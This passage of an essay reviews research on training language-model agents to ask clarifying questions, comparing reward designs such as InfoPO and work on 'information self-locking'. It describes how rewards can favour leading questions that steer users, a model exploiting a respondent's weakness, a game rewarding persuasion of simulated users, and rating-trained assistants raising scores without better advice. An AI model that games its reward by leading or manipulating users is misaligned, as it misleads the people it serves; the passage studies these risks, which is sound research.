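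The closest thing to direct evidence seems to be a model that wrote its own questions and learned which ones exploited a weakness in the respondent, without being told to look for one. But the answers it got were true, so the model learned to do less work, not to pursue a false goal. The fix also changed the respondent, which a company can't do with its customers.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also use a known answer. They measure how much a reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the right answer. Because the copy is frozen, the measure doesn't drift as training changes the questioner. They add 0.3 to the reward for asking when a request is ambiguous, and subtract 0.3 for asking when it is clear or not asking when it is ambiguous. GPT-4o simulates a user with a definite goal that never changes. The trained model asked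 questions in about 87% of the ambiguous cases and 26% of the clear ones. The questioner's reward would fall if it induced a wrong answer, so this design also removes the incentive the theory describes.

#### A reward without an answer key

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question when the reply changes what the agent does next, and combines this reward with a score for completing the task. The reward for questions doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Kong and colleagues prove that its average equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. A question whose answer the agent can foresee should therefore get none of this reward.

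The method used in practice differs slightly from the one in the theorem. It compares the probability of the agent's next action after the real reply with its probability after a placeholder, "No information found." Suppose a leading question always gets a yes, and the booking assistant then books the train with 90% probability, compared with 40% after the placeholder. The reward is ln(0.9/0.4), or about 0.81, even though the assistant knew what the user would say. The theorem would replace the placeholder probability with the action's average probability over the likely replies. Since the reply here is always yes, that average is also 90%, and the reward would be zero.

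The benchmarks specify what their simulated users want, so the task score should penalise booking the wrong trip. But the method gives the information reward more weight when the task scores don't distinguish between the agent's attempts, which is when a leading question would be hardest to catch. Kong and colleagues checked that high rewards mostly went to exchanges relevant to the task, but a leading question about the trip would also be relevant. One of the games they trained the agent on also rewards it for arguing a simulated user towards a given position, so the agent practises persuasion as well as asking questions.

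Other projects test for other faults. The simulated user in *IntentRL* (2026) checks questions for repetition and for relevance to what the user wants. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) found that rewarding helpfulness alone made a model ask too many questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains a model on a map of possible conversations prepared in advance, and rewards each question for the information it brings immediately and the information it makes available later. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) generates questions and answers from a user's profile, removes the answers step by step, and trains a model to ask for what is missing. The profile exists before the first question, so it can't include a preference that the questioning has changed. None of these projects appears to have tested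 whether the trained model leads its users.

#### Learning to ignore the answers

A model can also fail to learn from people even when it doesn't manipulate them. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models and rewarded them only for the final result. In one task, the model had to ask a simulated user to compare items and work out from the answers how much the user cared about various features. A useful comparison involves a trade-off, such as a cheap, slow trip against a fast, expensive one. The model's rewards rose during training, but its questions became no more informative.

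In a medical task, the researchers replaced every reply from the simulated patient with "Unknown". Before training, this cut the model's score by 10.75 points, from 41.25 to 30.50. After training, it cut the score by 5.5 points, from 61.00 to 55.50. The trained model scored higher but relied less on the patient's replies, and it stuck more closely to its first guess.

Zou and colleagues trace this to a feedback loop. A model that makes poor use of replies gains little from a good question, so training doesn't reinforce good questions, and without them the model has little chance to learn to use replies. They improved results by up to 60% by giving the model separate feedback on whether each question brought out new information and whether the model used it. The grid-world child also avoided asking, but it did so because the likely answer would have lowered its score. So a designer who sees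 an AI stop asking can't assume that it is avoiding unwelcome answers.

Researchers also continue to train assistants directly on ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains a small assistant to maximise its average rating across a conversation, as given by a simulated user or an outside judge. In *Is That Clear?*, people who had answered clarifying questions were more satisfied but accepted faulty recommendations unchanged more often. If real users supplied the ratings, asking questions might therefore raise the score without improving the advice.
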